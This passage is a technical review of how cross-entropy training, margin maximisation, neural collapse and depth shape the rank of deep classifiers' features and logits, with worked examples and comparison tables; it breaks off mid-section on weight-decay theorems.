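# Does cross-entropy training select low-rank features? Implicit bias, margins and the rank of deep classifiers

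## Classification, margins and the rank of features

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into one of K classes. Engineers usually train it by gradient descent, adjusting the weights in small steps to lower a loss function, most often cross-entropy, that measures its errors on labelled examples. Large networks have enough weights to fit every training label, and two networks that do so can still arrange the examples very differently in their internal layers. Rank is one measure of this arrangement, roughly the number of independent directions that the internal vectors occupy. A network that labels a hundred classes correctly may use ninety-nine directions, or as few as two. Theorists disagree about which rank gradient descent tends to reach, and why. Some of this disagreement arises only because different papers measure the rank of different objects.

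### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each input the last layer of the network outputs K numbers, the logits, one per class. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit. To train the network one needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them by exponentiating the logits z_1, ..., z_K and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

The cross-entropy loss on an example of class c is -log p_c, which is small when the network gives the right class a probability near 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_c) puts the loss in a more useful form:

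loss = log(1 + sum over wrong classes j of exp(-(z_c - z_j)))

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between the correct logit and the wrong ones, so adding the same constant to all K logits doesn't change it. The smallest of these gaps is the example's margin, which is positive exactly when the network labels the example correctly. The margin of a data set is the smallest margin among its examples. An example's margin m nearly determines its loss, which lies between log(1 + exp(-m)) and log(1 + (K-1)exp(-m)). With ten classes and a margin of 10, the loss is between 0.00005 and 0.0004.

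### Why the solution is a direction

With two classes, a linear model can use a single score w·x, the inner product of a weight vector w with the example x. This score represents the gap between the two logits. If each example has a label y of +1 or -1, the margin is y(w·x) and the loss is log(1 + exp(-y(w·x))).

Suppose a training set has two examples, (2, 1) with label +1 and (-2, -1) with label -1. The weight vector (1, 0) gives each example a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. Multiplying the weights by five raises each margin to 10 and lowers the loss to 0.00005. Scaling the weights up further always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the loss has no minimum.

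No finite weight vector minimizes the cross-entropy loss on a linearly separable data set, meaning one where some weight vector w* gives every example a positive margin. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof. The gradient would have to be zero at a minimum, but its inner product with w* is a sum of one term per example, and every term is negative because the loss always decreases as a margin grows. Gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the loss to zero, so the length of w must grow to infinity. With squared-error loss, a linear model that can fit its targets does so at finite weights, and gradient descent from the origin converges to the shortest weight vector that fits them.

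Weights that grow forever do not converge, but their direction, w divided by its length, can. The predicted label depends only on this direction. In the example above, the loss tends to zero along many directions, including (1, 0) and (2, 1), but at any fixed length these two give different margins and losses. At length 5, the margin is 10 along (1, 0) and about 11.2 along (2, 1), where the loss is about a third as large. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a linear model turns towards the direction with the largest margin. The corresponding theorems for networks of many layers are weaker.

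A tendency of this kind is an implicit bias, meaning that the training procedure reaches some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, though no penalty in the loss favours them. The bias depends on the algorithm; Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, also maximises a margin, but relative to a different measure of the weights' size. Weight decay is the explicit counterpart, and adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Any positive amount of it puts the minimum at finite weights, since the penalty grows without limit while the original loss cannot fall below zero. Theorists who include weight decay can therefore look for the best weights, while those who leave it out have to look for the direction the weights approach. They usually do this with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with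 infinitely small steps. The weights then follow a smooth path downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and the analysis leaves out both the step size and the noise from training on small batches.

### Rank and effective rank

The logit matrix Z has one column for each training example, containing that example's logits. With K classes and n examples in each class, it has K rows and nK columns. Its rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. The rank is 1 if the columns are all multiples of a single vector, 2 if they all lie in one plane through the origin, and so on. The singular values of Z give more detail than the rank. Multiplying the vectors of length 1 by Z produces an ellipsoid, possibly a flat one, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

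Hardly any singular values in a trained network are exactly zero, so experimenters use softer measures of rank. The most common is an effective rank, computed by dividing each singular value by their sum to get shares p_1, p_2, ..., and taking the exponential of the entropy, exp(-sum of p_i log p_i). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes that this effective rank lies between 1 and the true rank, and equals the true rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. For singular values 10, 1 and 1, the rank is 3 and the effective rank is about 1.8.

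Rank figures from different papers are not always comparable, even when the measures share a name. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the exponential, so three equal singular values score 1.1 instead of 3. It also applies the measure to a table of similarities between test examples, whereas *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* applies it to the covariance matrix of the features on the training set. Both matrices square the singular values of the features, which makes the spectrum more uneven. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1, for example, become 100, 1 and 1, which have an effective rank of 1.1 with the exponential. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use entropy and instead counts the singular values above a threshold.

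### Which matrix

Theorists usually split a classifier into a body, which turns each input into a vector of d numbers (its features), and a head, the last few fully connected layers, which turns the features into logits. One could ask about the rank of several matrices. The feature matrix of a layer has one column per training example. The class-mean matrix has one column per class, the average of that class's features. Each layer of the head has a weight matrix, and the last matrix is Z.

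In a head with no nonlinearity between its layers, the choice between measuring the rank of the features, the weights or the logits matters less than one might expect. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors, so a single low-rank layer forces low-rank logits. Low-rank logits do not, in general, require a low-rank layer. But *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) shows that in a linear model with weight decay, all the factors have the same nonzero singular values wherever the gradient is zero, so the features, weights and logits all have the same rank there.

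Most real heads have a ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can raise the rank. In the smallest example, with two classes, the matrix with rows (1, -1) and (-1, 1) has rank 1, but after a ReLU its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and its rank is 2. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, construct a network for ten classes whose last class-mean matrix has rank 5 before the ReLU and rank 10 after it, so measuring only after the ReLU would miss the low-rank structure. Because a ReLU can change the rank, Masarczyk and colleagues object to measuring it on the features before a ReLU, and measure the logits, which determine the network's decisions. The softmax can also raise the rank, so logits of rank 2 can produce a probability matrix of full rank K.

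### The unconstrained features model

The body of a modern network is too complicated for most proofs. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed to drop it. Their reasoning is that a very expressive body can send each training example to almost any feature vector, so one may as well treat the features as free variables and train them jointly with the weights that follow. The result is the unconstrained features model. Write H_1 for the matrix of free features and W_1, ..., W_L for the weight matrices of the head. Then

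Z = W_L ... W_2 W_1 H_1

which is a product of L+1 matrices. The original model has L = 1, and theorists call it deep when L is at least 2. A ReLU may or may not follow each of the matrices W_1 to W_(L-1). Versions with weight decay add a penalty on the squared entries of all L+1 matrices, the features included. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, leave the penalty out, and observe that the model without ReLUs is the same thing as a deep linear network whose inputs are all perpendicular to one another. (The network's first weight matrix can then place each input wherever it likes without disturbing the rest, which is what free features amount to.)

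Because the model contains no inputs, it cannot describe how a classifier treats new examples, and Garrod and colleagues call it primarily a model of optimisation. They also doubt the weight-decay version because it penalises the features directly, whereas weight decay in practice acts on the weights of the network body that produces them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a low-rank result in the model carries over to a real network.

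### Neural collapse

The model was built to explain a pattern found in experiments. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven data sets. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other data sets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Late in training, the features of the last layer before the logits moved towards a rigid arrangement, which they named neural collapse. The features of each class drew together at their class mean. After subtraction of their overall average, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible. The rows of the final weight matrix lined up with the class means, and the network increasingly assigned each input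 to the class with the nearest mean. Every run used weight decay, so we can't tell from these experiments alone whether the collapse came from an implicit bias or from the penalty.

The class means form a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. If every pair among K unit vectors has cosine a, their sum has squared length K + K(K-1)a. A squared length cannot be negative, so a is at least -1/(K-1), and the simplex attains this bound. The angle between class means is therefore about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a hundred.

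The standard way to write the simplex is as the columns of the K-by-K matrix

S = I - (1/K)11^T

where I is the identity matrix and 11^T the matrix filled with ones. Multiplying a vector by S subtracts the vector's average from each of its entries. A vector of identical entries goes to zero, and a vector whose entries already sum to zero stays as it is. S therefore has K-1 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0, and its rank is K-1. Under neural collapse the logit matrix is a positive multiple of S with each column repeated n times, so its rank is K-1 too.

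Some papers give the rank of neural collapse as K rather than K − 1. For example, Súkeník and colleagues use a model with squared-error loss and no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), and they define neural collapse with class means at right angles to one another, which takes K dimensions. Subtracting the overall average from K perpendicular vectors of equal length leaves a simplex, so the two definitions describe the same shape, with ranks that differ by one.

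### The smallest rank that classifies correctly

Neural collapse uses far more directions than correct classification requires. Suppose the logit matrix Z has rank 1. Every column is then a multiple of a single vector u. If the multiple is positive, the largest logit is at u's largest entry, and if it is negative, at u's smallest. If it is zero, all the classes tie. A logit matrix of rank 1 can therefore predict at most two classes, so classifying three or more correctly requires a rank of at least 2.

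A logit matrix of rank 2 is enough to classify any number of classes correctly. In Garrod and Keating's construction, each of the K classes gets a different unit vector in the plane, and the logit of class j on an example of class c is the inner product of vectors j and c. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when j is c and smaller otherwise, so the correct class always has the largest logit. The K-by-K matrix of inner products has rank 2 because all the vectors lie in a plane. Masarczyk and colleagues reach the same minimum by showing that a rank-2 logit matrix, once scaled up enough, gives softmax outputs of full rank. The neural-collapse rank equals this minimum for three classes, and the gap between them grows by one with each additional class.

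Bias terms lower the minimum rank needed to separate the classes for features but not for logits. Let the features be a single number h and give class j the score jh - j²/2, where -j²/2 is the bias. Class c scores highest at h = c, so one-dimensional features can separate any number of classes. The logit matrix, with the biases included, still has rank 2.

In two dimensions, the best arrangement is a regular polygon with K corners. With vectors of length 1, its margin is 1 - cos(360/K degrees), because the highest competing score for each class comes from its neighbour on the circle. This margin approaches 0 as K grows, while the simplex's margin, 1 + 1/(K-1), stays above 1. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) treats the polygon and the simplex as two cases of one problem, which is to place K vectors on a sphere in a given number of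 dimensions so as to maximise the smallest distance between any vector and the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region containing them). The paper calls the solution a softmax code, which is the polygon in two dimensions and the simplex in K-1 or more. When the number of dimensions is half the number of classes, a pair of opposite vectors along each axis is optimal and has a margin of exactly 1.

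| Classes | Polygon, rank 2 | Opposite pairs, rank K/2 | Simplex, rank K-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

For four classes, the polygon and the opposite pairs are the same square. With a hundred classes, halving the rank reduces the margin by about one per cent, while reducing the rank to 2 shrinks the margin by a factor of about 500. Jiang and colleagues also prove bounds suggesting that the number of dimensions needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

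These comparisons fix the length of the vectors, but cross-entropy does not. Multiplying a logit matrix by a positive constant multiplies every margin by that constant and leaves the rank unchanged. The hundred-class polygon has a margin of 0.002, and multiplying its logits by 507 raises the margin to 1. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same step for two classes, where any weights that separate the data can be rescaled until every margin is at least 1. A requirement on the margin alone, however large, therefore never forces the rank above 2. A large margin forces the classes apart into many directions only when the norm is also penalized, as in the max-margin problem, where the goal is to find the smallest weights and features that give every example a margin of at least 1. The disagreement over rank is largely about how the norm is penalized, which depends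 on the number of layers, and whether training reaches the solution with the smallest penalty.

There are three views on whether cross-entropy training selects low-rank features. The first is that depth makes solutions of very low rank reach a fixed margin with the smallest weight norm, so deep heads should end up below the neural-collapse rank of K-1, with or without weight decay. The second is that gradient descent ordinarily finds the neural-collapse simplex, which has rank K-1. The third is that several arrangements are stable, and the initial weights, layer widths and settings such as the learning rate determine which one a network reaches. Researchers can support more than one of these views. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues prove results that support the first and third. They had earlier proved, in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025), that a model with a single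 weight matrix after the features converges to neural collapse from a specially structured start.

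## How cross-entropy training becomes margin maximisation

All three views build on the same theorems, which describe where gradient descent takes a classifier after it has fitted its training labels. The theorems are complete for linear models but weaker for networks with several layers, and much of the dispute over rank depends on this difference.

### Why the closest examples decide the direction

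For a linear model with two classes and separable data, Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost every data set, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. Its share of the weights shrinks to nothing, so the direction of w(t) approaches the direction of ŵ. The starting weights and the step size affect only the remainder, provided the step is small enough for gradient descent to converge. The shortest vector with a margin of 1 also points in the direction of largest margin, because a direction whose margin is g at length 1 needs a length of 1/g to reach a margin of 1. For the two examples used earlier, (2, 1) and (-2, -1), ŵ is (0.4, 0.2).

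Training leads to the max-margin direction because the loss has an exponential tail. An example x with label y and margin m pushes the weights towards yx with a strength of about exp(-m) once m is large. Suppose the direction of the weights has nearly settled, and weights of length 1 in that direction give one example a margin of 1 and another a margin of 2. When the weights reach length 10, the closer example pushes about 22,000 times harder than the other. At length 20 the ratio is about 485 million. Late steps therefore come almost entirely from the closest examples, called support vectors, and the accumulated weights end up as a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This is the optimality condition for ŵ, and since the problem is convex, any vector that meets the condition and gives every example a margin of at least 1 solves it. Losses with a polynomial tail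 don't lead to the max-margin direction, because the ratio between the two pushes stays fixed as the weights grow and the distant examples keep their influence.

The same reasoning gives the rate of convergence. When the weights have moved a distance g along ŵ, the size of the gradient is proportional to exp(-g). So g grows at a rate proportional to exp(-g), which means it grows like log t, where t is the number of steps. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the weights' direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving that error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

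Soudry and colleagues looked for the same slow drift in a convolutional network, which their theorem does not cover. They trained it without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last weight layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, but the loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because larger weights raise the loss on every image the network misclassifies.

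For K classes the model has one weight vector w_k per class, the rows of a matrix W. Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost every separable data set the rows again grow like log t, towards the solution of

minimise the sum of ‖w_k‖² subject to w_c·x - w_j·x ≥ 1

for every example x, with c its class and j any wrong class. The quantity to minimise is the squared Frobenius norm of W, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Adding the same vector to all K rows changes none of the gaps, so in the smallest solution the rows sum to zero, and the rank of W is at most K-1. The bounded remainder has no such limit. It can carry directions left over from the starting weights, whose size relative to the rest falls only like 1/log t, so a long run lowers the effective rank slowly and may never lower the true rank.

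Ravi and colleagues extended the K-class theorem to other losses with exponential tails, according to *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025). That paper also reviews two-class methods that divide the gradient by its size, so that the steps no longer shrink along with the loss. With these methods, the error in the margin falls like 1/√t, or like 1/t² with a suitable form of momentum, instead of 1/log t.

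### Networks with several layers

In a deep classifier, the features train together with the last-layer weights, so the logits are no longer linear in the parameters. The theory still applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^D for some fixed D. A network of D fully connected or convolutional layers without bias terms, with ReLUs between the layers, is homogeneous because each layer contributes one factor of c. The unconstrained features model is also homogeneous, with D = L+1. Bias terms break homogeneity, as do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

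Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, divide the margin by the D-th power of the norm of all the weights, which gives a normalised margin that depends only on the direction. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every label is right, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases under gradient flow. Their key inequality shows that the smoothed margin must grow whenever the direction of the weights is turning, and at a rate that depends on the square of the turning speed. But the normalised margin has a finite maximum, so the direction cannot go on turning quickly for ever. At the moments when it barely turns, the weights nearly satisfy the first-order conditions of a max-margin problem. For K classes, with θ standing for all the weights together, the problem is

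minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to z_c(x; θ) - z_c'(x; θ) ≥ 1

for every training example x, with c its class, and every wrong class c'. With n examples per class that makes nK(K-1) constraints, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

The first-order conditions are called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. At a KKT point, every constraint holds and θ is a non-negative linear combination of the gradients of the gaps that equal exactly 1. To first order, no small change in the weights can then shorten θ without pushing some gap below 1. A KKT point is the counterpart of a point with zero gradient in an unconstrained problem.

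Lyu and Li prove, for losses including cross-entropy with K classes, that any limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT point. They do not prove that the direction converges, and they give a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that it does converge for two-class networks built from the usual homogeneous layers, because its path has finite length. If the network's gradients also vary smoothly enough, the gradient ends up parallel to the weights. In their experiments, the margins of the CIFAR images settled both in a homogeneous version of AlexNet and in a DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has skip connections and biases.

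In the unconstrained features model, the objective becomes half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of H_1, W_1, ..., W_L. Its solution is the neural-collapse simplex when L is 1, and the first view depends on the solution for larger L. Weight decay also leads to this problem. According to Lyu and Li, Wei and colleagues showed in 2019 that in homogeneous networks the global minimum of the penalised loss approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. This is a stronger result than convergence to a KKT point, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum. At a fixed positive penalty, the minimum is generally only near a max-margin solution.

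### What a KKT point does not guarantee

A KKT point is the optimum in a linear model, but in a network it may be a saddle or a poor local optimum, because the constraints are no longer convex. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU neurons and two inputs, (1, 1/4) and (-1, 1/4), that have the same label. Under standard random initialisation, there is a fixed positive probability that the first neuron starts active on both inputs and the second on neither. A neuron that is inactive on every input receives no gradient, so the second neuron never changes. Only the first neuron learns, and its weights turn towards (0, 1), the only direction that gives both inputs the same positive activation.

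That network needs a squared norm of 8 to reach a margin of 1. If each neuron instead responded to only one input, a squared norm of about 3.9 would be enough. The point that gradient flow reaches isn't a local optimum, because slightly adjusting both neurons at once reduces the norm needed for that margin. The gap grows without bound as the two inputs approach opposite directions. With 1/100 in place of 1/4, the squared norms are 200 and about 4.

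For fully connected linear networks with a single output, Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the global optimum at any depth. Their proof uses rank-one layers, which a network with three or more classes cannot have. So with K logits, these theorems do not rule out a classifier converging to a KKT point with a larger norm than the optimum and a different rank. The third view depends on that possibility.

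Gradient descent can take a very long time to approach the maximum margin. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate, and after 10,000 epochs its normalised margin was 0.00018 and still rising. When they instead raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the same number of epochs brought the loss below 10^-800 and the margin to 0.0012, nearly seven times higher. The first network was therefore far from its limit after training almost thirty times as long as the longest runs in which Papyan, Han and Donoho observed neural collapse. A classifier trained for a few hundred epochs may likewise be far from the rank that the max-margin problem predicts, and its rank may depend a good deal on its initialisation.

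### Balanced layers

One fact about the layers holds throughout training. In a deep linear network under gradient flow, the difference

W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) - W_k W_k^T

between two adjacent weight matrices never changes, because the chain rule makes the two terms grow at the same rate. Their eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the two layers. Without weight decay the weights grow without limit while the difference stays what it was at the start, so it matters less and less, and the two layers end with matching singular values relative to their size. The directions match as well: the strongest output direction of one layer becomes the strongest input direction of the next. Theorists call this balancedness.

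Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, used balancedness to prove that with two classes and separable data every layer approaches rank one. This low rank comes from the shape of the output, so it isn't strong evidence that depth favours low rank. The network outputs one score, so its last weight matrix is a single row, which has rank one, and balancedness makes the earlier layers approach rank one too. The same conclusion holds for any strictly decreasing loss that tends to zero, including losses that don't maximise the margin.

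With K classes the last matrix has K rows, and balancedness passes its rank down to the earlier layers. That rank is at least 2 when there are three or more classes. The two-class theorem therefore implies that the layers share a rank, but not whether that rank is 2, K-1 or something in between. It also cannot show an effect of depth on the classifier, because a matrix with one row has only one singular value, which leaves depth nothing to redistribute. Ji and Telgarsky prove that, for almost all data and under a mild condition on the support vectors, a deep linear network with one output converges to the same max-margin predictor as a linear model. The effect that the first view describes requires an output matrix with several singular values.

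### The optimiser and the norm

The Frobenius norm appears in the results so far because they concern gradient descent, whose step is the steepest way down when the size of a step is measured by the sum of its squared entries. Other norms give different steepest steps. For linear models with K classes and cross-entropy, Fan and colleagues prove that normalised steepest descent converges to the largest margin relative to the norm that defines its steps, for a family of norms that includes the Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms. The Frobenius norm gives gradient descent. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and its steepest step replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient by 1. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and its steepest step keeps only the gradient's top singular direction, so each update has rank one.

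The three norms grow by very different amounts when a weight matrix gains an extra direction. If a matrix's only singular value is 10, adding a second of size 1 raises the Frobenius norm by about 0.05 and the nuclear norm by 1, and leaves the spectral norm unchanged. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) shows the consequences in a small example. The single input is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and the score is the sum of each entry times its matching weight. The paper calculates the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 under the Frobenius and spectral norms, and the same arithmetic gives the nuclear case.

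| Norm | Singular value 10 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 10 | Diagonal of the smallest weights | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1/3, 1/3 | 2 |
| Frobenius | 10 | 10.05 | 14.14 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.89 |
| Nuclear | 10 | 11 | 20 | 0.5, 0 | 1 |

For a single matrix under the spectral norm, adding a second direction doesn't increase the norm until its singular value exceeds the first, so the solution uses both equally. Under the Frobenius norm, increasing a singular value adds almost nothing to the norm when the value is small, and more as it grows. Under the nuclear norm, each unit of singular value adds the same amount in any direction, so the solution puts everything into the direction that increases the margin most. In a deep linear network, gradient descent penalises the Frobenius norm of every layer, and the first view depends on the combined penalty this puts on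 their product.

*Towards The Implicit Bias on Multiclass Separable Data Under Norm Constraints* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NucGD, an optimiser built around the nuclear norm to enforce low-rank structure. At each step, NucGD estimates the strongest direction iteratively, which takes less computation than a full decomposition.

The spectral case matters more in practice because of Muon, an optimiser that has drawn wide interest for training large language models. Idealised Muon takes the exact spectral step, but the version people run divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, then approximates the step with five rounds of a polynomial. Wu and colleagues prove that, on separable linear problems with two classes, this version converges to the direction that maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. As the loss vanishes, the gradient becomes tiny next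 to the constant. The polynomial only rescales such small inputs, so the update becomes a rescaled gradient. Without the constant but with a fixed number of rounds, training can converge to a direction that maximises neither the Frobenius nor the spectral margin.

A normal run probably does not get that far. The five rounds together multiply very small singular values by about 485, and the default constant is 10^-7. By this arithmetic, the update becomes a rescaled gradient only when the gradient's norm is well below 2 × 10^-10. The CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues still had a training loss of 0.00003 after 4,000 epochs. The spectral margin, or something near it, is probably the better guide to a Muon run of ordinary length.

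Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, behaves similarly. Fan and colleagues prove that, without the small constant added to this estimate, Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest absolute entry of the weight matrix. With the constant, their experiments show Adam first moving towards that margin and then, after unrealistically long training, drifting towards the Frobenius-norm margin. The largest absolute entry has little to do with rank. It is 1 both for a matrix filled with ones, which has rank 1, and for a matrix of ones and minus ones, which can have full rank.

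Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend these results to multi-layer networks. Adam without its stability constant moves towards KKT points of the max-margin problem in which the norm is the largest absolute weight. For Muon with exact steps, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorems assume two classes, a decaying learning rate, smooth activations (which excludes ReLU) and convergence of the weights' direction. The KKT caveat applies here too. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out that AdamW, the common variant of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, is closer to minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight than to maximising a margin. Theorems about the rank that gradient flow selects therefore need a separate argument before they apply to models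 trained with Adam, AdamW or Muon.

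## The view that depth selects low-rank solutions

In the unconstrained features model, we can calculate which rank of the logit matrix Z needs the smallest weights and features. If the head has no ReLUs, many sets of weights and features have the same product Z, and gradient descent and weight decay both favour the set with the smallest sum of squared entries. That smallest sum depends only on Z's singular values. When the head has one layer (L = 1), it is proportional to their sum. When L is large, it depends mostly on how many of them are nonzero, so a low-rank Z keeps the sum of squares small even if Z's own entries have to be large.

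### From squared weights to singular values

In the simplest case, every matrix is a single number. Among the ways to write 16 as a product of two numbers, 4 × 4 has the smallest sum of squares, 32, whereas 2 × 8 gives 68. With four factors, the smallest sum is 16, from 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. In general, the sum of squares of L+1 factors with product σ is smallest when the factors are all equal, and it is then (L+1)σ^p, where p = 2/(L+1).

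Matrices follow the same rule, one singular value at a time. If the layers are at least K wide, the least value of

‖H_1‖² + ‖W_1‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²

over all matrices whose product is Z equals

(L+1) × (σ_1^p + σ_2^p + ...), with p = 2/(L+1)

where the norms are Frobenius norms and σ_1, σ_2, ... are the nonzero singular values of Z. To reach this value, give every factor the singular values σ_i^(1/(L+1)), and line up the strongest output direction of each factor with the strongest input direction of the next, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, give a short proof that no other choice is cheaper. A version of Hölder's inequality for singular values shows that the sum of the σ_i^p is at most the geometric mean of the L+1 squared norms. The geometric mean is never more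 than the ordinary average, which completes the proof.

The sum of the σ_i^p is the p-th power of the Schatten quasi-norm. When L is 1, p is 1 and the sum is the nuclear norm. As L grows, p approaches 0, every nonzero singular value contributes nearly 1, and the sum approaches the rank. A singular value of 100 contributes 100 when L is 1, 10 when L is 3 and 2.3 when L is 10. A singular value of 0.01 contributes 0.01, 0.1 and 0.43 for the same values of L. So when L is 10, enlarging an existing direction increases the sum very little, while adding a new direction increases it substantially even if that direction is weak.

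Kamber and Parhi analyse squared-error loss, where the effect is easiest to see. They approximate a fixed target matrix by a product of matrices with weight decay. The best product keeps the target's singular vectors and adjusts each singular value separately. With two matrices and a penalty strength of 1, it subtracts 0.5 from every singular value above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero, so a value slightly above the cutoff becomes a value slightly above zero. With four matrices and the same penalty strength, the cutoff is about 0.94, and a value just above it becomes 0.63. The deeper product therefore either removes a direction or keeps it at a substantial size.

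### Three solutions for ten classes

A low-rank logit matrix has fewer singular values than the simplex, but they must be larger to give the same margin. To see which effect is stronger, take one example per class and scale each logit matrix until its margin is exactly 1. (With n examples per class, every singular value grows by a factor of √n. This multiplies the cost of every matrix by the same amount, so the order doesn't change.)

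The simplex matrix S has K-1 singular values of 1 and already has a margin of 1, so the sum is K-1 at every depth.

The paired solution groups the classes in pairs. Its logit matrix has K/2 blocks along the diagonal, each with rows (1, -1) and (-1, 1), and zeros elsewhere. On an example of class c, the logit of c is 1, the logit of its partner is -1 and the rest are 0, so the smallest gap is 1. This is the arrangement with two opposite vectors on each axis. The matrix has K/2 nonzero singular values, all equal to 2, so the sum of their p-th powers is (K/2) × 2^p.

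The regular polygon has two equal singular values. At a margin of 1, each of them is

(K/2) / (1 - cos(360/K degrees))

which is 26.2 for ten classes. The sums for ten classes are then as follows.

| L | p | Simplex, rank 9 | Pairs, rank 5 | Polygon, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
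| 10 | 2/11 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Limit | 0 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The simplex has the smallest sum of the three only when L = 1. The pairs have a smaller sum than the simplex from L = 2, and the polygon's sum falls below the simplex's at L = 4 and the pairs' at L = 5. The polygon's singular values grow quickly with the number of classes, but this barely raises the L at which its sum becomes the smallest. With a hundred classes, each of its singular values is about 25,000, and its sum still becomes the smallest at L = 5, where the sums are 99 for the simplex, 63 for the pairs and 59 for the polygon.

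The same comparison gives general thresholds. For an even number of classes, the pairs are cheaper than the simplex when (K/2) × 2^p is less than K-1, or equivalently when

2^p < 2 - 2/K.

When L is 1, the left side is 2 and the condition never holds. When L is 2, the left side is 1.59, so K must be at least 6. When L is 3, the left side is 1.41, and four classes are enough. The left side keeps shrinking as L grows. If the number of classes is odd, one class is unpaired and gets a single diagonal entry of 1, which adds 1 to the sum. The condition then requires at least seven classes when L is 2 and five when L is 3. So the simplex is not optimal when L is 2 and K is at least 6, or when L is at least 3 and K is at least 4. With three classes, the simplex already has the minimum rank of 2, and the pairs are never better. For four or five classes and L = 2, this comparison doesn't show which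 solution is optimal.

None of these three solutions necessarily has the smallest sum. For example, we can label ten classes with the ten pairs of letters from A, B, C, D and E (AB, AC and so on), and set the logit of a class on an example to the number of letters its label shares with the example's label, minus 0.8. The correct logit is 1.2 and the wrong ones are 0.2 or -0.8, so the margin is 1. This logit matrix has rank 4, and its four nonzero singular values are all 3, so its sum is 4 × 3^p. The sum is 6.9 when L is 3, 6.2 when L is 4 and 5.8 when L is 5, each less than all three table entries for that L. From L = 6, the polygon has a smaller sum. The rank that minimizes the sum for ten classes probably falls in several steps as the head gets deeper, until it reaches 2.

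### The theorems with weight decay

Garrod and Keating study this model with cross-entropy and weight decay of strength λ. Wherever the gradient is zero, the layers share their singular values in the way described above, so the loss depends on Z alone:

cross-entropy of Z + (λ/2)(L+1)(σ_1^p + σ_2^p + ...)

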